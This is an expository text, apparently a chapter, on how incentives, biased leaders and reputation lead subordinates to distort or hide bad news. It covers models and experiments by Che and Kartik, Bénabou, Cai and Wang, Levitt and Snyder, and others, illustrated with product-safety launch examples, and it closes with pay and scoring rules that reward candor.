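A complete audit of the paperwork can miss an easy test, because the records are accurate. The auditor would have to check the test itself by running it on products she knows are unsafe. If she runs the product manager's test on ten of them, about four will pass. A test that passed only 5% of unsafe products would pass four or more of the ten about once in a thousand tries, so even a small trial would show the difference. This check is harder when nobody has products known to be unsafe, as with a new kind of system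 whose failures nobody has seen yet. The auditor must also want to find out, which may depend on who pays her.

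## Where a superior's bias comes from and when organizations want it

So far, the gap b between the leader and the team has been a fixed number. The gap can come from her stakes, her beliefs or an earlier commitment, and its source affects how hard her subordinates look for evidence and whether that evidence can change her mind. Organizations sometimes have good reasons to choose a biased leader.

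### A bonus for launching

Suppose that in the launch example, the company gains 1 from a safe launch and loses 4 from a harmful one. The leader feels those gains and losses in full but also gets a bonus g for launching, whatever happens afterwards. She launches if

(1 − r) − 4r + g > 0,

so her threshold is (1 + g)/5. A bonus of 2 raises it to 0.6. A bonus of 4 raises it to 1, and then no evidence of danger will stop her. If she gets the bonus only when the launch goes well, her threshold is (1 + g)/(5 + g), or 0.43 with a bonus of 2 and 0.56 with a bonus of 4. However large that bonus is, strong enough evidence will still stop her.

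Having a stake in an outcome can also change what people believe about it. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) cites an experiment by Mayraz in which people earned money for accurately predicting a future price. Their predictions still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high or a low price. He also cites a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, which found that mid-level managers in mortgage securitization were more likely to buy a house at the peak than real estate lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. Since the managers risked their own money, they probably believed what their firms were saying about house prices. A leader who gets a bonus for a launch may be just as sincere when she says the risk is small.

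### Advisers who disagree about the facts

People with no bonus at stake can also hold different prior beliefs and know that they do. In a 2005 model by Eric Van den Steen, which Bénabou summarizes, managers with a strong vision tend to attract employees who already share it, because agreement makes it easier to motivate and coordinate people. These employees agreed with the manager before she hired them, so they aren't yes-men.

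Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) shows what a manager loses by surrounding herself with such people. Suppose a manager must decide how many weeks of testing a product needs. She and her adviser both want the right number, but she expects it to be 10 and he expects it to be 12, each with a variance of 4. The adviser can try to run a pilot study, whose estimate would also have an error variance of 4, so either of them would move halfway from their own guess to the estimate if they saw it.

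The pilot would reduce the remaining variance from 4 to 2, a gain of 2 for any adviser. An adviser who disagrees with the leader gains more. He expects the pilot to indicate 12 weeks, which would move her from 10 to 11 and cut what he sees as her mistake from 2 weeks to 1. The squared mistake would fall from 4 to 1, so he gains another 3, for a total of 5. If the effort of completing a pilot with probability p lowers the adviser's payoff by 10p², a like-minded adviser completes one 10% of the time and the one who disagrees 25% of the time.

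This assumes that the leader sees the result. If the adviser can hide it and claim he has no pilot, there is an equilibrium in which he hides any estimate between about 5.7 and 9.7 weeks. He reveals lower estimates because they convince even him that 10 weeks is too long. When he reports nothing, the leader suspects he is hiding a reassuring result, so she chooses 9.9 weeks instead of 10. This effect, which Che and Kartik call prejudice, gives him another reason to seek a result he can show her, and he now completes a pilot 28% of the time.

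The leader expects the adviser to hide about 40% of the results he gets. Her average squared error is still lower with him (3.56) than with a like-minded adviser who hides nothing (3.8). Che and Kartik prove that some difference of opinion is always better than none in their model. When the difference is small, the adviser hides very little but has a noticeably stronger reason to look for results.

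An adviser who shares the leader's estimate but wants two extra weeks of testing expects the evidence to leave her at 10 weeks on average, so if results are public, he works no harder than a like-minded adviser. If he also expects the evidence to support more testing, he completes a pilot 45% of the time, compared with 5% if he expects it to indicate only 8 weeks. A safety team that wants caution but privately thinks the product is fine therefore has little reason to test it.

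### Leaders who would have to admit a mistake

A leader may also go ahead with a launch because canceling it would show that she was wrong to announce it. Suppose half of all leaders are able and always judge a product correctly, while the other half are right only half the time. Products are equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A leader judges a product safe and announces its launch, then learns from a private test that it is dangerous.

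If she cancels, her board learns that she isn't one of the able leaders. If the board expects every leader to go ahead after an announcement, it will believe there is a 50% chance she is able when she goes ahead. She will launch a product she knows is dangerous if keeping that reputation is worth more to her than her share of the harm. If failures become known half the time, she can expect to keep only half as much reputation by going ahead, so she is more likely to cancel.

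Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut modeled this kind of escalation in 1989. In their model, managers stick with a failing project because switching would damage their reputations. In Prendergast and Stole's 1996 model, managers overreact to new information early on to look talented. Later they react too little, because changing course would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong.

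The leader in this example has no false beliefs for the team to correct. Showing the board the test results would work better than repeating the test for her, because once the board knows that the product is dangerous, going ahead no longer protects her reputation.

### When looking away spreads

In Bénabou's model, a whole organization can ignore a warning that everyone has seen. People feel hope or dread while they wait for an outcome, so they have a reason to talk themselves out of believing bad news. Whether they do depends on how their colleagues act.

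Suppose each employee of a firm will gain 1 from its strategy if it is sound and lose 2 if it is flawed, and there is a 90% chance that it is sound. An employee's result depends 20% on his own decision to carry on with the strategy and 80% on his colleagues' decisions. Carrying on takes effort worth 0.1. He also feels hope or dread worth 30% of the result he expects. Then everyone sees evidence that the strategy is flawed. The table shows an employee's payoff.

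| | He faces the facts and stops | He looks away and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| His colleagues face the facts | 0 | −0.2 |
| His colleagues look away | −2.08 | −1.89 |

If his colleagues stop, he loses more by carrying on than he gains in hope. If they carry on, he will lose 1.6 because of them whatever he does, and accepting the bad news adds 0.48 of dread. Ignoring it makes his final loss slightly larger but replaces the dread with hope. He can't fool himself completely, because he knows he tends to ignore bad news, but he can remain 90% confident.

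Both realism and denial can therefore sustain themselves, even though denial leaves everyone much worse off. An employee whose result depended only on his own decision would accept the facts unless his feelings had more than seven times as much weight. Bénabou finds that denial spreads only when it harms other people. If colleagues' optimism helps, as it can on a sports team, it makes the bad news less bad and easier to accept.

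The same reasoning explains why denial usually spreads downward. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager ignores bad news, while the manager loses little if the workers are too optimistic. The workers therefore tend to adopt the manager's attitude, and they have much less influence on hers.

A subordinate in this position may honestly report what he believes, so rewarding honesty won't reveal a concern he has talked himself out of. Bénabou argues that organizations should protect dissenters in advance, because people who are already in denial may want to silence them. His evidence about whole organizations comes mainly from case studies and official investigations, such as those into NASA's shuttle accidents. He acknowledged that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm.

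### The case for a biased leader

A leader's bias can motivate people to work. In a 2000 model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, a chief executive who favors one line of business encourages employees to develop ideas for it. Suppose an engineer can develop an idea at a personal cost of 4 and will earn 10 if the firm adopts it. If a neutral leader would adopt it 30% of the time, the engineer expects to earn 3 and doesn't develop it. If a leader who favors that line of business would adopt it 50% of the time, the engineer expects to earn 5 and develops it.

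Bias can also help people coordinate. *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture* (Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, 2012) gives the example of Sony under Howard Stringer. Engineers, film companies and retailers each hesitated to invest in Blu-ray until they knew the format would last, but it could succeed only if they all invested.

In their model, a leader announces a plan, her staff act, and she then makes the final decision after learning more. If the staff expect her to change the plan, each of them guesses the change from his own information, so their actions are poorly coordinated. A resolute leader, who trusts her first impression more than she should, reduces this problem. The firm can't get the same result by penalizing a rational leader for changing the plan, because it would want to cancel the penalty once the staff had acted, and the staff would foresee this.

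Bolton and colleagues' formulas imply that the ideal bias can be small. Suppose the leader's first impression, her later information and each employee's information all have an error variance of 1. The best leader then overestimates the precision of her first impression (the reciprocal of its variance) by 12.5%. This bias lowers the firm's average loss only from 0.735 to 0.733, while a leader who never changes her mind raises it to 1.

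Resoluteness is more dangerous when the leader's later information comes from watching her staff. If they expect her to ignore what they do, they follow her announcement, so she learns nothing from them and is right to ignore them. Bolton and colleagues call this a dictatorial equilibrium, and it is always possible. A better equilibrium, in which the staff act on what they know and she learns from it, exists only if she isn't too sure of herself. If she observes their average action with an error variance of 0.02, overestimating the precision of her first impression by more than about 4% rules out this better equilibrium. The 12.5% overestimate that was ideal before would now prevent her from learning from her staff.

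Bolton and colleagues also find that a leader's optimism doesn't have the benefits of resoluteness. Staff correct for a leader who always leans the same way, so coordination hardly changes, but her decisions get worse. Their case for resoluteness therefore doesn't support choosing a leader who always underestimates risk. In *Conformity and Leadership in Organizations*, Matsuno concludes that a culture of conformity is best when people's actions reinforce one another, and a culture of anticonformity is best when their actions substitute for one another.

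### Subordinates who may balk

A leader also needs people to carry out her decisions, and they may put in little effort. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, model an informed decision-maker who chooses a project and an implementer who may prefer a different one. They find that this disagreement encourages her to use objective information and makes her choices more credible, but reduces the implementer's motivation.

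A simple example, not taken from their paper, shows how this can work. Suppose a launch has a 40% chance of succeeding if the engineers work hard on it, and the leader has evidence that is right 80% of the time. The engineers dislike the project and will work hard only if they think it has at least a 50% chance. If she always launched, they would learn nothing from her decision, still put the chance at 40%, and not work hard. If she launches only when the evidence is favorable, they put the chance at 73% and work hard. When the evidence is unfavorable, she can launch at most half the time before they stop working hard. If the engineers were willing to work hard at a 40% chance, she could launch every time.

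Some evidence suggests that independent subordinates improve decisions. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013), in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*, studied top executives who had joined their firms before the current chief executive took over. Firms with a smaller share of these executives were less profitable and had lower shareholder returns after large acquisitions, even after controlling for board independence. This is a correlation, and poor performance may lead firms to replace their executives.

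### Which leaders new evidence can move

In Che and Kartik's model, shared evidence narrows a gap in beliefs but not a gap in preferences. Suppose one leader expects a product to need two weeks less testing than the team does. Another shares the team's expectation but wants two weeks less because her stakes are different. The table shows the gap between each leader's choice and the team's as they all see more pilot studies, whose errors are independent and have a variance of 4.

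| Pilot studies | Gap if they differ in beliefs | Gap if they differ in stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| 3 | 0.5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 9 | 0.2 weeks | 2 weeks |

With more evidence, the first leader will eventually agree with the team, so another pilot is worth paying for. The second leader will also plan a longer test if the pilots support one, but she will always want it to be two weeks shorter than the team does. A leader who is committed to a date she announced may keep to it even if she agrees with the team about everything.

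A leader's beliefs may not respond to evidence as they do in the table. If she believes a product is safe because the alternative is too unpleasant to think about, as in Bénabou's model, she may dismiss the ninth pilot as easily as the first. Treating her as someone who merely started from a different prior would then be a mistake, even if she sincerely describes herself that way.

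## What experiments and workplace data show

Economists find it hard to test these models inside real firms. To tell whether a subordinate shaded a report, a researcher has to know what the subordinate knew and wanted, and company records rarely show either. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) therefore uses laboratory experiments, where the experimenter assigns the private information and sets how far the players' preferences differ.

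### More honesty than cheap-talk theory allows

In each round of the experiment, a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number to one member of a pair, the sender. The sender sent a message naming a number, or let the computer name one at random from a set the sender chose. The other member, the receiver, then picked a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's pick exceeded the true number by a fixed gap, which both knew. The participants were mostly UCLA undergraduates, in three main sessions of 28, 32 and 32 people. No two people played each other more than once, so nobody could build trust with a particular partner.

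The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the participants did. A correlation of 1 means two numbers moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| Preference gap | Truth and message (theory / actual) | Message and choice (theory / actual) | Truth and choice (theory / actual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
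| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

The results supported Crawford and Sobel's main prediction. As the gap between senders' and receivers' preferences grew, messages became less informative and receivers relied on them less. In theory, messages should carry no information (called "babbling") once the gap exceeds 2.5, but they were still somewhat informative at a gap of 4, which experimenters call over-communication.

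The messages were informative even though many of them were inflated. When a sender with a gap of 4 said "5," the true number averaged 3.25; it was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in 29%. A receiver who believed the message and chose 5 would have earned about 70 points on average, compared with about 80 for one who discounted it and chose 3.

Most receivers didn't discount the messages so well. At a gap of 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected from ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders benefited from the receivers' trust, earning 36.9 points compared with the 29.5 that theory predicts. At gaps of 1.2 and 2, both sides' average earnings were close to the predictions.

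Earnings can match the theory even when behavior doesn't, because the errors partly cancel out. Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of the participants into types. Some senders told the truth, and others named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. Some receivers believed the message, and others subtracted the gap from it. Suppose the truth is 5 and the gap is 4. An honest sender says "5," and a suspicious receiver chooses 1. A dishonest sender says "9," and a trusting receiver chooses 9. Both receivers miss by 4, but each would have chosen 5 if they had swapped senders. Such mismatches explain why, at gaps of 1.2 and 2, choices tracked the truth slightly less well than theory predicts, even though messages tracked it better.

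In their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) call over-communication a persistent theme of experiments with one sender and one receiver. They describe an experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers didn't. Theory predicted that buyers would distrust every claim and trade would collapse. When sellers could talk, more trades went through, mainly because gullible buyers bid too much, often more than the asset was worth. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) also found over-communication among Taiwanese participants, although participants came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three possible truths.

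Economists have two main explanations for why people depart from the theory. People may dislike lying, or they may not think through how the other side will respond. Cai and Wang's types fit the second explanation, because a sender who exaggerates by exactly the gap between his preferred action and the receiver's assumes that the receiver will believe him. Participants who played 31 rounds showed no clear learning, which suggests that inexperience is not the whole cause.

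In one game from a 2001 experiment by Andreas Blume and colleagues, one type of sender wanted the receiver to know his type, while a second type preferred to be mistaken for the first. In theory, imitation should have made the first type's claim worthless. The second type did often imitate the first, but after 35 rounds of this game the first type still got his favorite outcome every time.

Senders don't always stay honest, however. In Minozzi and Woon's *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), two senders with private preferences sent messages to one receiver at the same time. They also over-communicated, but they consistently exaggerated, and exaggerated more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. A leader who hears from a safety team and a product team, and isn't sure what either wants, is closer to this situation than to Cai and Wang's.

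These results weaken the theory's predictions of abrupt changes in behavior. In the launch example, a leader with a threshold of 0.59 obeyed every warning and one with a threshold of 0.61 ignored them all. Real people probably wouldn't switch so abruptly. Some teams would report honestly past that point, and some leaders would listen. But decisions wouldn't necessarily improve, since a leader who can't tell which teams are honest may trust the wrong ones, as the receivers at a gap of 4 did. The theory seems better at predicting how much a preference gap harms decisions than at predicting what people will say.

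### Hiding an unlikely danger to look competent

Reputation can push reporters the other way, toward revealing less than the theory allows. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) reports an experiment that closely matches the earlier example of testers who are either experts or guessers. Each ball had a colored shell and a hidden colored core. The core's color represented the truth, but the reporter saw only the shell. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, in which shell and core always matched, as with an expert's test. Otherwise the shell predicted the core no better than a coin flip. An evaluator saw the report and then the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher.

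Blue was always the more likely color, so an orange shell was like a test result that indicates an unlikely danger. The prior chance of an orange core was either 40% or 20%. As in the earlier example, honesty can be an equilibrium only if that chance is at least 25%.

In the experiment, 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan each played 64 rounds. Before seeing the shell, reporters chose whether to report its color truthfully or to say "blue" regardless. Once they had some experience, they chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when the prior chance of orange was 40%, and 37% of the time when it was 20%. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but much smaller than one might expect from a theory in which honesty is possible in one case and impossible in the other.

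The averages combine reporters who behaved very differently. About 41% mostly hid orange shells at both the 20% and 40% priors, and 30% were mostly truthful at both. Another 15% mostly reported honestly at the 40% prior and hid the shell at the 20% prior. Hiding is an equilibrium at both priors, but honesty is one only at 40%, so the theory fits every group except the consistently truthful reporters. Whom a company puts on a safety team may therefore matter as much as how likely everyone thinks the danger is.

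At the lower prior, the evaluators' ratings made it worthwhile to hide an orange shell. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave reporters an average of 59 for an "orange" report that proved right and 17 for one that proved wrong. A "blue" report got 56 if it was right and 30 if it was wrong. A reporter who saw an orange shell knew the core had a 43% chance of being orange, so he could expect a rating of about 35 if he reported honestly and 45 if he said "blue." At the higher prior, honesty raised the expected rating by only 2.4 points, so the many reporters who hid orange shells there lost little.

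The evaluators also misread the reporters. When nearly everyone has a reason to say "blue," a wrong "blue" report is weak evidence that the reporter was uninformed, because an informed one would often have said the same. Evaluators should therefore have scored a wrong "blue" report higher at the lower prior, but they gave it 30 points there and 35 at the higher prior. Meloso and colleagues show that this could happen if evaluators mistake accuracy for honesty. When a computer that treated every report as honest replaced the human evaluators, reporters at the higher prior learned to tell the truth.

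Meloso and colleagues contrast their results with experiments on cheap talk, where senders reveal more than theory predicts. Whether the contrast holds depends on the benchmark. At the higher prior, an honest equilibrium exists, and reporters told the truth less often than it would allow. At the lower prior, theory rules out honesty altogether, yet 37% of plans were truthful, so reporters there also revealed more than predicted.

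In an article from Bocconi University, Ottaviani concludes that firms should trust experts more when a question is uncertain and less when the firm already has accurate information. By that reasoning, "no problem found" means less when everyone already expected no problem. The experiment can't show whether reporters would also invent dangers, because anyone who saw a blue shell had to report it as blue.

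### Bosses who pay for agreement, and bosses who don't pay

Meloso's reporters went along with what everyone expected and had no boss whose opinion they could copy. *Ingratiation* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014) came closer to the everyday idea of a yes-man. Managers in the experiment saw how well workers had done a task and what opinions they held, then divided unequal payments among them. In one treatment, workers could change their stated opinion after learning the manager's. In another, they could do the same but the payments were random, which showed how far people conform when they have nothing to gain by it.

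Workers shifted their opinions strategically, and managers rewarded those who agreed with them. The rewards were larger when workers could not change their opinions, so managers seem to have partly recognized the flattery. These results support the prediction that people will agree with someone who controls their pay, but they don't isolate Prendergast's explanation. In his model, the boss rewards agreement because she has no better evidence of careful work. These managers could see the workers' performance and favored agreement anyway, which is closer to the favoritism that Prendergast and Topel describe.

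Prendergast's model also assumes that a firm can commit to paying for work the boss perceives as good. In *Worker Empowerment and Subjective Evaluation*, MacLeod, Valle Lara and Zehnder (2020) studied what happens when the boss can keep the money. Their four laboratory experiments had 852 participants, who played as workers and employers. The worker chose high or low effort, and high effort cost him 10 points but made a valuable result much more likely. Nobody saw the result, but the employer got a private impression of it that was right 75% of the time, and the worker got one that matched hers 75% of the time. The employer then decided whether to pay him a bonus of 50 points.

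In the first experiment, with 204 participants, employers paid the bonus in only 25% of cases where their own impression was good, and in 5% where it was bad. Workers chose high effort 40% of the time. In a second version of the game, a worker who felt cheated could destroy up to 100 of the employer's points, giving up one of his own points for every ten he destroyed.

With this threat, employers paid a bonus 57% of the time after a good impression and 29% after a bad one, so the threat made them more generous in both cases. Effort rose only to 48%, and the increase could easily be due to chance. Low effort still earned workers more than high effort, before counting the cost of any conflict. Workers who had made an effort, got a good impression of the result and received no bonus retaliated 64% of the time, even though the employer may have had a bad impression of it.

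Letting the two sides talk first didn't solve the problem. In the second experiment, with 176 participants, 86% of workers who couldn't retaliate said they would make a high effort, but only 52% of choices were high effort. Among workers who could retaliate, 79% said they would make a high effort, and 59% of choices were high effort. The damage from retaliation exceeded the gains from extra effort in both experiments. The threat of retaliation produced a net gain only when MacLeod and colleagues combined a code of conduct with a formal complaint procedure.

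These experiments bear on an early step in Prendergast's argument, but they don't test yes-men behavior directly because the workers never reported on the state of a project. Subjective evaluation motivates people only if they expect the evaluator to act on what she sees. If they don't, a bonus gives them little reason to work or to guess her opinion. The conformity Prendergast describes is therefore more likely where workers trust the bonus.

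### Analysts, loan officers and directors

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from jobs in which researchers can compare reports with what later happened. Stock analysts, for example, publish forecasts of earnings that companies later announce. Keane and Runkle (1998, quoted in Meloso and colleagues) argued that these forecasts must show what analysts really expect because "analysts' livelihoods depend on the accuracy of their forecasts."

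Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that both accuracy and optimism helped stock analysts' careers. Among analysts with similar accuracy, those who were more optimistic than their peers were more likely to move to a more prestigious brokerage house. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had underwritten, keeping their jobs depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

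This is good evidence that employers reward an optimistic slant, but weaker evidence that analysts adopt it on purpose. Sincere optimists would benefit in the same way, and brokerage houses may hire and promote them. The study also concerns forecasts that the employer wants customers to believe, and an employer can want optimistic forecasts for the public and accurate ones for itself.

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank that routinely moved loan officers from one borrower to another. When an officer expected to hand over a borrower soon, his reports to the bank became more accurate and contained more bad news about the borrower's ability to repay. A successor would probably discover any problem, and an officer's career suffered more when a successor exposed bad news than when the officer reported it himself.

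The approaching handover changed the officer's incentives but not his job or employer. A sincere optimist would have had no reason to become gloomier just before it, so officers had probably been softening or withholding bad news, or avoiding looking for it. Unlike a tester who hides an unexpected result, an officer had a reason to hide a borrower's trouble whatever his boss believed, because it reflected badly on him as the manager of the loan.

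Directors who vote against a board's proposals leave a record of their disagreement. Ma and Khanna (2016), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that independent directors of Chinese listed companies were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left. This fits the idea that people hesitate to oppose the person who appointed them. The finding is harder to interpret than the loan officers' reports, because a chair may leave when a company is in trouble, which also gives directors more to object to.

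### What each study could detect

Each study could detect only the distortions its design allowed. Cai and Wang's senders could exaggerate, but they had no documents to withhold and no boss's opinion to echo. Meloso's reporters could hide an unwelcome signal but couldn't invent one. The loan officers could have softened their judgments, left out facts or failed to ask questions, and a rise in bad news before a handover is consistent with all three.

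The studies show that conformity, exaggeration and the suppression of bad news all occur, but not which is most common when a subordinate can choose among them. A leader needs to know this to judge which way to correct a report. The people studied were mostly students, finance workers and company board members, and none were safety staff reporting to a leader who wanted to launch. To measure distortion in such a team, a researcher would need to record members' private estimates of the risk before they learned the leader's view, then compare those estimates with the report they later sent her.

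## Pay and evaluation rules that reward candor

The bank that rotated its loan officers got them to report more bad news because hiding a problem became riskier than admitting it. A company can also try to make bad news less harmful to the person who reports it. But the rewards that get people to work hard on a project also give them a reason to keep it going. If a manager earns a bonus only when his project succeeds, a warning that gets the project canceled also ends any chance he had of earning the bonus.

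### Paying for an early warning

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, worked out what it costs to get a manager to give a warning he would otherwise withhold. In their model, the manager chooses whether to work carefully, then privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it to a superior, who can cancel the project. The manager's pay can't fall below a minimum, which is zero in the example below.

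Suppose the project earns the firm 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, so it breaks even at a 50% chance of success. If the manager is careless, the chance of success, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Careful work costs him 1 and makes high values of x more likely than low ones (the probability density is 2x), which raises the average chance of success from 50% to 67%.

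If the superior never cancels, careful work raises the chance of success by one sixth, so a success bonus of 6 is just enough to motivate it. The manager gets the same bonus whatever he reports, so he has no reason to hide bad news. Levitt and Snyder show that the superior doesn't have to pay extra for warnings whenever her response leaves it clear how the project would have turned out, as when she licenses a backup technology and lets the project run.

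Cancellation does obscure it. A manager who expects a 40% chance of success would give up 2.4 on average by speaking up, so the firm has to pay him something for a canceled project. But careless managers then collect this payment more often than careful ones, because their projects look bad more often. To keep careful work worthwhile, the firm has to raise the success bonus too. Levitt and Snyder's formula for the bonus is

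c / (H − L),

where c is the cost of careful work, and H and L are the averages, under careful and careless work, of x or the cancellation cutoff, whichever is larger. The payment for a canceled project is the cutoff times the bonus. A project that fails without a warning earns the manager nothing.

| Superior's rule | Pay for success | Pay for a canceled project | Manager's average pay | Firm's average profit |
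|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | 6 | none | 4 | 29.3 |
| Cancels below 40% | 9.3 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 34.4 |
| Cancels below 50% | 12 | 6 | 8.5 | 33.2 |

The best cutoff for canceling a project is about a 40% chance of success, even though a project with a 45% chance loses 10 on average. Levitt and Snyder prove that a superior who wants careful work always gains by promising to let some losing projects run. Canceling a project near the break-even point saves almost nothing but still weakens the manager's incentives.

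She will find this promise hard to keep, because once she hears "45%" she wants to cancel. The manager knows this, so if she can't commit, the only cutoff he will believe is 50%. Suppose the project could earn or lose only 50. The firm's profit would be 14.3 with the best promise, but 12.3 if she canceled everything below 50%. She could get 12.7 by paying nothing for canceled projects, hearing no warnings and letting every project run. A superior who can't stop herself from acting on bad news may therefore prefer not to hear it. Levitt and Snyder suggest she can restrain herself by being too busy to intervene or by moving the project team off site.

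Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018), in *When and How to Reward Bad News*, study an agent who divides his time between looking for proof that a project will work and proof that it won't, and who draws a wage while the project continues. A reward smaller than that wage doesn't make him look for bad news any sooner, and a larger one costs the firm more without any added benefit. The firm should therefore pay either nothing for bad news or as much as it pays for good news. In some cases, it should reward bad news only when the project looks promising at the start, because it will then rarely have to pay the reward.

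### Weaker incentives and safer jobs

A manager on a flat wage also loses no pay by being honest, and Levitt and Snyder think this partly explains why firms use weak incentives. In the example with stakes of 100, a manager on a flat wage is careless but honest, and the firm makes 25, much less than with early-warning pay. With stakes of 30, the firm makes 7.5 with a flat wage and 6.5 with the best scheme that motivates careful work. Prendergast's argument for flat pay was different because the worker in his model was trying to match the boss's opinion rather than protect a project.

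A flat wage doesn't protect an employee who expects to be fired over bad news. Levitt and Snyder quote the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who asked his staff after a string of flops to tell him what was wrong, "even if it means losing your job." Sun (2024) models an agent who can hide bad news, at some cost, from an evaluator who may fire her.

The expert in Davies' model gives vague advice to protect his reputation, but he will be precise if the client guarantees either that he will keep his job or that he will lose it. Similarly, neither a tester with a secure job nor one on a final contract has a reason to be vague. But the company then keeps some incompetent people or loses some good ones. It also gives up the effort people make to build a reputation, as in Holmstrom's model.

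Job security can also affect what people look for. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, compares repeating a familiar method with trying a new one that will probably fail. Suppose a tester has two rounds to find defects. A familiar test has a 50% chance of finding one in each round. A new test has a 40% chance in the first round. If it finds a defect, its chance rises to 80% in the second round. If it doesn't, the tester can return to the familiar test. Starting with the new test finds 1.02 defects on average, compared with 1 for using the familiar test twice.

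If the company pays him for each defect but fires him when he finds none in the first round, he expects 0.72 paid defects from starting with the new test and 0.75 from starting with the familiar one, so he never tries the new one. If it keeps him on and pays only for defects in the second round, he expects 0.62 from starting with the new test and 0.5 from the familiar one, so he tries the new one. The second scheme is Manso's combination of tolerance for early failure and reward for later success. In Manso's model, firing has mixed effects because the threat also discourages shirking.

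*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the idea with 379 participants, most of whom ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district, but the best location was near a school.

| Pay scheme | Participants who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
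| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods, but poor early profits end the game | 45% |
| The same threat, with a severance payment | 65% |

Severance undid part of the damage from the threat of dismissal. However, the computer recorded every profit, so nobody could hide a failure. The experiment therefore supports severance as a way to get people to explore, but provides little evidence on whether it makes them report what they find.

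### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

A company can also pay people for accurate forecasts, but some formulas reward dishonest ones. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a system will cause harm after launch. The company deducts pay in proportion to the gap between his forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if there is harm and 0 if there isn't. An honest forecast gives an average gap of 0.42 and a forecast of zero gives 0.3, so he reports no risk.

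Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best by reporting exactly what he believes. The best-known example, the Brier score, squares the gap. If the tester believes the risk is p and reports q, his average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on his report, and it is smallest when q equals p. If he believes the probability is 30%, his expected penalty is 0.21 if he reports that honestly, 0.25 if he reports 10% and 0.3 if he reports 60%.

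This works if he cares only about the score. If he also wants to stop the launch, he may accept a worse score. If a completely wrong forecast carries a $10,000 penalty, raising his forecast from 0.45 to 0.7 would cost him $625 on average, even if every system were launched and scored.

But if the tester's warning stops the launch, there is no outcome to score. Suppose the leader stops any launch with a reported risk above 0.6. The company pays the tester 1 minus his penalty after a launch and a fixed amount after a stop. No fixed amount keeps every tester honest. If it is more than 0.75, a tester who believes the risk is 50% will exaggerate to stop the launch and collect it. If it is less than 0.84, a tester who is certain of harm will report 0.6, let the launch go ahead and collect 0.84.

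A small change to the rule solves this. After a launch, the company pays the tester the fixed amount, plus whatever his forecast gains or minus whatever it loses relative to a standard forecast of 0.6. A tester who believes the risk is 30% expects to gain 0.09. One who believes it is above 60% can let the launch happen only by forecasting 0.6 or less. He expects to break even at exactly 0.6 and to lose money at anything lower, so he gains nothing by hiding his warning. The rule works only if the leader announces her threshold and keeps to it.

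### Separate advocates for and against

Scoring a report requires an outcome to compare it with, but a company can also pay people according to the decision it makes. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) uses such payments to explain why organizations often assign a different person to argue for each side. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument in a form that is easy to work through.

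Suppose a company plans a limited trial of a product. It would delay the trial if it had only evidence of a serious flaw, and move to a full release if it had only evidence that the product is unusually safe. It would go ahead with the trial if it had both kinds of evidence or neither. Looking for either kind costs an investigator 1 and succeeds 40% of the time.

A single investigator who looks for both kinds of evidence changes the decision 48% of the time, compared with 40% if she looks for only one. The difference is small because opposing findings cancel out. The second search is therefore worthwhile for her only if she earns at least 12.5 for a changed decision. Her average pay is then 6, for work that costs her 2. If two advocates each look for one kind of evidence, each changes the decision in her favor 24% of the time, and a bonus of about 4.2 for doing so covers her costs. The company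 then pays the two advocates a total of 2 on average.

The savings shrink if evidence arrives gradually. Once one advocate has found a flaw, the other can no longer win a full release, so she stops looking unless the company also pays her when the trial goes ahead. She may then be paid for doing nothing. Beniers and colleagues show that the company can reduce this waste by having the advocates search in turn, though the decision takes longer. They compare this to European budgeting, where spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then argues for cuts.

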